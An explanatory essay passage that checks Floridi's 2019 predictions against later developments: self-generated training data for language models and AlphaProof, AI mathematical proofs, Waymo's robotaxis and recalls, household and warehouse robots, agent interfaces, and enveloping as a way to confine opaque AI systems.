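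A problem that it solves in two attempts out of eight, for example, earns 0.75. The rule steers the model towards problems that are hard but not impossible, and as the model improves, old problems become too easy to earn much. The researchers started the process with a single trivial program that returned its input.

They tested the trained models on human-written problems in coding and mathematics. A 7-billion-parameter model already specialised in code improved its average score from 40.2 to 50.4. That was 1.8 points above the best comparable model, whose developers had used tens of thousands of human-written problems. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code.

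This is the nearest thing to AlphaZero among language models, but the "zero" in the name applies only to the later training. AlphaZero started with random parameters, while these models had already learnt from a huge body of text and code. Their gains also depended on the starting model. Among the code models, one with 3 billion parameters gained 5.7 points and one with 14 billion gained 13.2. Llama 3.1, a general model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, gained only 3.2 points, from 16.0 to 19.2, and did slightly better when researchers trained it on human-written problems instead.

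Researchers disagree about how far such training can take a model beyond what it learnt from people. It may teach the model new ways of reasoning, or mostly make it more reliable at finding solutions it could already reach occasionally. The Llama result fits the second view, since training has little to reinforce if the model rarely finds a good solution. But the result does not settle the question, because repeated small improvements could still add up to something new, as they did in chess.

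### Mathematics as a game

Mathematics is the best test of Floridi's conditional, because mathematicians have already turned much of the subject into a game with constitutive rules. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs. A user states a theorem and applies "tactics", small commands that each take the proof a step further, and a core program checks that the finished proof follows from the axioms. People were proving theorems long before Lean existed, but a proof that follows Lean's rules is a real proof, so these rules, unlike football's, can generate real examples of the activity they govern.

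*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind modelled on AlphaZero. A neural network suggests tactics and estimates how hard the rest of the proof will be, and a search procedure explores the most promising continuations. The system loses one point for each tactic it uses, which favours short proofs. It learns from every statement it proves or disproves.

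AlphaZero could start every game from the same position, but mathematics has no single starting point that leads to every problem. AlphaProof therefore needed a large supply of statements. The researchers took about 1 million problems written in ordinary language and had a language model translate them into some 80 million Lean statements. Mistranslations did no harm, because each was still a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove.

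Before any of this, the network had learnt from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, and then from about 300,000 steps in proofs that people had written in Lean. The main training used the equivalent of 20 days of computation on 4,000 of Google's specialised chips. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a separate geometry system, it earned a silver medallist's score, though it took days to solve problems that contestants had to finish in hours.

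For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also practised on variants that a language model had generated, such as simpler or more general versions of the problem. On two sets of difficult competition problems, this raised the share it solved by 15 percentage points compared with a long search alone. The system was producing its own exercises as well as its own solutions, which is close to what Floridi had in mind.

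The table shows what each of these systems took from people and what AI systems produced.

| System | From people | From AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | The rules of the game | All the training games |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Trillions of tokens of text, questions, correct answers | Worked solutions |
| Absolute Zero | Text and code for the original model | Problems and solutions |
| AlphaProof | Text and code, proof steps, about 1 million problems | Lean translations, variants, proofs and disproofs |

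In 2026 AI systems moved from competition problems to famous open ones. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture (Aaronson, 2026, *The Mathocalypse*). The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, finding even a slightly better approximation than the standard one is intractable. On 24 November the company released a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, which means that the number of operations needed to multiply two *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n* to the power 2.25. The best exponent known in 2024 was about 2.371 (Maier, 2026, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*). Both results have Lean versions. In November Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, with 17.4 million lines of Lean code (Aaronson, 2026, *The stochastic parrots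 have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*).

These results draw partly on earlier human work. OpenAI's first proof that the exponent was at most 9/4 built on a theory of Volker Strassen's, who began the subject in 1969. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, complained that OpenAI's paper kept naming earlier works without explaining why they applied. But she also said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", in messages that her husband, Scott Aaronson, posted on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*. A system that could only rearrange existing proofs would be unlikely to invent such a code.

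Nobody outside the laboratories can say how much of this ability came from self-made data. An unreleased model that OpenAI has not named wrote the matrix paper, as Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* states that the proof of an earlier result in geometry came from a general-purpose reasoning model, not a system trained specifically for mathematics. That proof therefore did not come from a mathematical counterpart to AlphaZero, but the model may still have been trained heavily on checked answers, as general-purpose models can be.

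Floridi's conditional makes two predictions, and mathematics supports the first better than the second. He was largely right that AI would become the best player, at least at proving statements that people have already singled out as important. He also expected AI to generate fully synthetic data for the game, but the language models whose training is public all used human text. Lean's rules determine whether a proof is valid, but not which theorems are worth proving or which ideas are likely to help. So far, systems have learnt much of that from people.

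The checker still matters, even for models this strong. In October OpenAI withdrew three algebraic geometry manuscripts after a sign error was found, and according to Maier, none had a Lean version.

### What the industry calls synthetic

Most people now use "synthetic" more loosely than Floridi did. In *From Synthetic Data to the Reshaping of Approaches to Representation*, on the Blog of the APA, the semiotics doctoral student Carla Fissardi defines synthetic data as data that AI systems generate "based on a real dataset". Floridi would call this hybrid data. He would also call text written by a language model hybrid, since the model learnt to write from people.

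DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, learned from data that people and models had both helped to make. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore had people rewrite some of it in a more natural style, had a language model rewrite more examples in the same way, and had people check the results. DeepSeek used thousands of these examples to train R1, then passed R1's abilities on to smaller models.

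Floridi's general forecast has come true by the looser definition. Fissardi thinks synthetic data are gradually replacing real data in training. But the change has been uneven, and it is hardest to measure in pretraining, the initial stage in which a model reads huge amounts of text. DeepSeek deliberately put no synthetic data into the pretraining of the model behind R1, but Guo and colleagues noticed that some of the web pages in the training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. A developer who collects only "natural" text from the web can therefore end up with hybrid data by accident, and may not know how much.

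For a time, many researchers feared that training on machine-written text would ruin later models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues published experiments in *Nature* in which they trained each generation of a small language model on text from the previous one. Rare content disappeared first, and eventually the output became nonsense, an effect they called model collapse. The damage was much smaller when they kept a tenth of the original human data in every generation. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that year that developers do not normally throw their old data away. When they kept the human text and added machine-written text to it, their models did not collapse.

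Another difference is that Shumailov's models learnt from whatever the previous model had written, mistakes included. When answers are checked before training, the checker removes many of the mistakes, so each round adds information about which answers are right. AlphaZero could train entirely on its own games for the same reason.

### Where nobody knows the rules

Floridi expected AI to keep needing data from real patients for diseases such as brain tumours, and current practice with synthetic medical data supports him. Hospitals often cannot share patients' records, so developers can use an AI system to produce artificial records with the same statistical patterns but no identifiable people. The system needs real records first, as Fissardi's definition implies. Artificial records can help protect privacy or balance a data set, but developers cannot learn from them how a disease behaves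 in patients whom nobody has observed.

AI's best-known success in biology also depended on observation. AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, learnt from a public database of more than 170,000 protein structures. Scientists had been building the database since the 1970s.

Training on checked answers has nevertheless reached medicine. *RLVER* lists medicine among the fields where researchers have used it, and DeepSeek's science questions included some on health. A model can practise on an exam question about brain tumours because the question has a correct answer. This practice may well make the model better at diagnosis, but someone had to study patients to find that answer.

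The most promising way round this is to check answers by experiment. Guo and colleagues suggest that future models could use biological or chemical reagents to test their answers in the real world. An AI system might then choose thousands of experiments and learn from the outcomes without waiting for people to write questions. In Floridi's terms the results would still be historical data, because they would record real events. Experiments on cells would also take as long as the cells took to grow.

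## Has the world been adapted to AI, or AI to the world?

Floridi expected AI to succeed in the physical world mainly through enveloping, which means redesigning the surroundings to suit machines. His examples of cars, laundry and shoelaces are a way to check how much of this people have had to do since 2019.

### Driverless cars

Floridi thought driverless cars would become a commodity "the day we can successfully envelop the environment around them". They are now a business, though not yet a commodity. Waymo, which Alphabet owns, gave 15 million rides in 2025 and operates in 15 American cities, according to *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). A spokesperson quoted in the Miami Herald in May 2026 said it was giving over half a million rides a week. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go was giving about 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025.

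Yet Waymo has only about 4,000 cars, according to Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (2026), and nobody can buy one. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo and several other businesses lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026.

Waymo's cars drive among cyclists, delivery vans and careless drivers in cities that nobody rebuilt for them. The company chooses where and when they drive. It maps an area in detail, tests its cars there and opens a service with a fixed boundary. In October 2026 it announced nearly 250 square miles of extra coverage in five markets within a week, according to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*. The boundary shuts out only unfamiliar places, unlike a dishwasher's box, which shuts out everything the machine can't handle.

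The cars also get help from people. In *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff assisted cars at 161,824 stops in California in the third quarter. That is about four for every 100 rides, or one every 206 miles. The service still grew, reaching 1,528,823 rides in the state in September, 50% more than a year earlier.

When the cars fail, Waymo can improve them or restrict where they go, and it has done both. It has used restriction to deal with flooding. Early in 2026 the company found that on faster roads its cars might slow down and then drive into standing water. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*, a filing with the American road safety regulator, Waymo says it is still developing a final remedy. In the meantime it changed its maps and weather rules to keep cars away from roads likely to flood.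 Every affected car had this update by 20 April, according to NHTSA.

Waymo first tried to solve the problem of freeway construction zones by improving its cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes cars that entered these zones and drove through them at speed, sometimes because they did not recognise them. Waymo had installed new software on all its driverless-capable cars by 29 June, and it resumed freeway driving at the end of July after a pause of more than two months. Then three cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near San Francisco. California banned Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, citing this incident and another involving highway patrol cars (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide. It had previously opened freeway service in only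 five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

So Floridi was partly right about cars. He expected people to adapt the environment before the cars spread. Instead, the cars became good enough for many ordinary streets, and Waymo restricts their use where they are not. Lanes, kerbs and traffic lights may count as earlier enveloping, but they already existed in 2019, so they can't be the change he was waiting for. He also suggested an airport shuttle as a plausible early case, but the first large market was taxis on city streets.

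His doubts about the village school bus look sounder. He thought its route was very unlikely to be enveloped, because the driver has to cope with snow, country roads and missing signals. Waymo's services are still urban, and weather still stops them. ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) reports that on 23 November the company suspended its whole Bay Area service because of forecast storms and exceptionally high tides, although officials had also asked human drivers to avoid unnecessary journeys. To handle snow, Waymo is mostly improving the car. Its *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025) describes heated sensors and software that distinguishes snow, slush and ice, then adjusts speed and braking to the available grip. If that works on rural roads, the bus could become driverless without anyone adapting the village to it.

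Waymo's cars would stop for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo updated the software in November 2025, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that month. The district wanted the cars kept away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). A bus's flashing lights and stop arm are about as clear a signal as a road can offer, so a well-marked environment doesn't guarantee that a machine will behave properly in it.

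### Machines for housework

Floridi was sceptical of TEO, an 80-kilogram humanoid robot that researchers in Madrid had taught to iron. He thought the future of housework looked more like Effie and FoldiMate, two box-shaped machines for ironing and folding clothes.

FoldiMate showed a prototype at the CES trade fair in January 2019 but closed without bringing the machine to market. Effie, which its British makers had advertised for about £700, never became a common appliance. Seven Dreamers, the Japanese developer of a wardrobe-sized folding machine called Laundroid, went bankrupt in April 2019, a month after Floridi's essay came out.

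Dishwashers and washing machines still work well, so these failures don't show that enveloping is a bad idea. But FoldiMate's owner would have had to clip each garment to the front of the machine by hand. Picking a shirt out of a heap and straightening it is a large part of folding it, whereas loading a dishwasher is a small part of washing up, so the machine would have left people with much of the difficult work. TEO had a similar limitation, because someone had to put the shirt on the ironing board.

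Since then robots have become much better at the difficult part. Physical Intelligence, a company in San Francisco, described a robot control model called π\*0.6 in November 2025 that can fold laundry in real homes. Its training works roughly as follows:

1. The model learns from recordings of people operating the robot remotely.
2. The robot tries the task by itself, and a person takes over to correct it when it goes wrong.
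3. A second model estimates how close the robot is to finishing, which shows whether each action helped more or less than expected.
4. The first model trains on all of this experience, with the better and worse actions labelled, and learns to produce the better ones.

On some of the hardest tasks, this more than doubled the robot's hourly completions and roughly halved its failure rate. It is a modest physical counterpart to training a language model on its own attempts. But a robot makes its attempts far more slowly, and people still supply the first demonstrations and the corrections.

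These experiments mostly used robot arms on a stand or a wheeled base, so they don't prove that Floridi was wrong about androids. The better test is NEO, a humanoid that 1X began selling to households in October 2025 for $20,000, with deliveries planned for 2026. When Joanna Stern of the *Wall Street Journal* tried it before the launch, a person controlled it remotely the whole time, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher. 1X planned to let owners book a remote operator for chores that NEO couldn't yet do alone.

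Floridi's essay doesn't consider that an android could load a dishwasher. The dishwasher would do the washing, as he would expect, and the android would do the loading that people now do. NEO's early performance hardly shows that this will become common. But because homes already suit human bodies, a machine with arms and legs could be useful in them without replacing the appliances he favours.

### Tying a shoelace

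Tying laces is Floridi's main example of a simple but difficult task. His preferred solution was Nike's HyperAdapt 1.0, a self-lacing shoe from 2016. Each shoe has a sensor, a battery and a motor that tightens cables around the foot, so Nike didn't need a robot that could tie a bow.

This worked technically, but it never replaced laces. A redesigned object has to compete with the ordinary one, and most people can tie their shoes for free, while the HyperAdapt cost $720 at launch. In early 2019 a faulty software update stopped some owners from controlling a later model with their phones, and Floridi mentions such problems in a footnote. Nike withdrew the phone app in 2024 and said it was no longer making new versions of the shoes.

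In *ALOHA Unleashed* (2024), Tony Zhao and colleagues at Google DeepMind taught two robot arms with simple two-fingered grippers to tie laces. A person moved a matching pair of arms by hand, and the robot copied each movement while cameras recorded the scene. The researchers collected more than 5,000 lace-tying demonstrations this way, then trained a neural network to produce about a second of arm movement at a time from the camera images. The network starts from random numbers and refines them in steps until they form a plausible movement, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture.

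The robot succeeded in 70% of trials when the researchers had arranged the shoe and laces neatly beforehand, and in 40% when they had not. The shoe lay on a table with no foot in it. Both rates are far below what a seven-year-old can do, and the difference between the two rates shows that some enveloping still helped. But the laces were ordinary, and the grippers were much cruder than a hand.

The experiment supports one part of Floridi's argument and counts against another. The researchers turned a difficult problem into a complex one, because thousands of recordings and a great deal of computation made up for the robot's lack of skill. But they mostly left the environment alone and trained the machine instead. If training can turn difficulty into complexity, Floridi's distinction between difficult and complex problems may be right even where his advice to envelop them is unnecessary.

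### Warehouses

Enveloping has worked best in warehouses. Amazon announced in July 2025 that it had deployed its millionth robot. Many of these are low, flat machines that slide under a set of shelves, lift it and carry it to a worker. They follow markers on the floor in an area that people normally stay out of. Amazon has arranged the building so that the robots don't need to recognise a book or avoid a child. One company owns the whole space and repeats the same task millions of times, so it can recover the cost of the redesign.

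Amazon has also begun adapting machines to its existing warehouses. Vulcan, a robot it introduced in 2025, uses a sense of touch to push items into crowded fabric compartments and take them out, work previously done by hand. Amazon said Vulcan could handle about three quarters of the types of items in its warehouses. The robot still depends on an enveloped building, because other robots bring the shelves to it.

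### Software made for people

Software developers face the same choice, since they can build a separate interface for AI or let it use the one people use. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic published in November 2024 and OpenAI and Google soon adopted, is a standard for building separate interfaces. If an AI agent has to find a train, the railway's server gives it a list of available functions, with a description of each and the information it requires. The agent requests trains from Leeds to York after 9 a.m., and the server returns structured text, so the agent never has to find a button or close an advertisement. Some website owners also publish a plain-text guide to their pages for language models. This is enveloping almost exactly as Floridi describes it, and it is much cheaper than rebuilding a road.

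Other agents use the ordinary website. They receive an image of the screen, decide where to click or what to type, and look at the next image. In *OSWorld* (2024), Tianbao Xie and colleagues tested this on 369 everyday computer tasks. People completed about 72% of them, and the best AI system about 12%. By early 2026, the leading models had roughly caught up with people on a revised version of the test. Developers still build special interfaces because these are faster and more reliable. Amazon would probably keep its marked floors for the same reason, even if its robots could manage without them.

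The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI does work that nobody has redesigned for it. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The AI agent gets the same brief and files as the human freelancer, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for two other leading models.

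Nobody simplified the projects in those 13 months, so the improvement came from the AI systems. This is strong evidence that the need for enveloping can shrink quickly, at least for office work. Floridi could point out that the briefs and files were already digital, and that people had been moving such work onto computers for decades. The researchers also left out jobs that require talking to the client, and the best system still fails on more than half of the projects. But the files were made for people, in formats that people use. Digitising everything, which is enveloping in the broad sense, has clearly helped AI, but fitting each task to a machine's weaknesses, which is enveloping in the narrower sense, matters less than it did.

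### Enveloping as a safeguard

Early reaction to the essay was brief and friendly. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, summarised it and called it "well reasoned". Floridi presents the envelope mainly as a way to make machines succeed, but other researchers later treated it as a way to keep machines safe.

Scott Robbins made this argument in *AI and the path to envelopment* (2020). Some useful AI systems are too opaque to provide the explanations of their decisions that many people want. Robbins proposes confining such a system to a physical or virtual space where it can do its job without hurting anyone. To build that space, people need to know the system's training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries, but not how it reaches each decision. Waymo's flood restrictions follow this logic, because the company could keep cars off risky roads before it had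 worked out how to make them recognise deep water.

Aleksandre Asatiani and colleagues (2021) studied how this works in an organisation, in *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*. They interviewed staff at the Danish Business Authority, a public agency that registers companies and checks their filings, about its machine-learning projects. The agency had to account for its decisions, but some of its most accurate models were hard to explain. The researchers found that it handled this by limiting what each model did, choosing the training data carefully, and controlling the models' inputs and how their results were used. For example, a model might flag a document and leave the decision to a case worker.

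They call this "sociotechnical" envelopment because the limits depended on people as well as software. Someone had to notice when a model was no longer reliable, and specialists had to agree with case workers on what it was for. These arrangements let the agency use a model that was more accurate but harder to explain, where it might otherwise have had to choose a simpler one. The study shows that envelopment can work in an office, but it can't show how often it does, because it covers a single agency, in a country with well-organised public records, that the researchers chose as an example of success.

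Robbins's approach becomes harder to apply as systems become more general. Anyone can write down the function and boundary of a model that checks signatures, but not those of an agent that can use any website, unless its developers restrict it. Progress that lets systems perform well with less enveloping therefore also removes a safeguard that enveloping provided.

### Who adapts to whom

Floridi had worried since 2013 that people might end up adapting to their machines. Andrea Lavazza and Mirko Farina developed the point in the journal *Topoi* in 2023, where they argued that enveloping requires turning more and more of life into data. They think that full privacy protection may become structurally impossible, that workers may lose some freedom, and that people may learn to avoid ideas and behaviour that don't fit the logic of AI.

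Amazon's warehouses provide some evidence for the worry about workers. In 2020 the news organisation Reveal reported, using the company's internal records, that serious injuries had been about 50% more common in warehouses with robots than in those without. Workers no longer walked between shelves, but they had to pick items much faster. Gordon Burtch and colleagues later found fewer severe injuries in robotic warehouses but more minor ones. The robots may have removed some dangers, but workers had to keep to a pace that the new system made possible.

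Contributors to a symposium on Floridi's 2023 book, hosted by the online forum Syndicate, discussed the political side of enveloping. Massimo Durante, a philosopher of law, suggested that spaces with constitutive rules, like a chessboard, make behaviour easier to predict and therefore to govern. Floridi agreed, and added that citizens may end up living under such rules without noticing them, let alone consenting to them. Alessandro Blasimme asked whether people are the purpose of enveloping or merely one of its means. He also had the impression that the book presents enveloping as a process with a momentum nobody can really stop.

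Floridi answers that people can design it better. He told ISSNAF in 2026 that we are digitising the world to fit AI instead of making AI intelligent enough to fit the world, and that this "is a choice, and it is ours". The first claim is too simple after π\*0.6 and the Remote Labor Index, since developers are now doing a good deal of both. The second is in tension with his reply to Durante, where he wrote that digital technologies exert "relentless pressure" to make environments artificial, and that the open question is how to manage this, not whether it will happen.

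How much choice people have also depends on who controls the space. California could order Waymo off its freeways because the roads are public and the cars need the state's permission. An Amazon warehouse worker has far less say in how the company arranges the floor.
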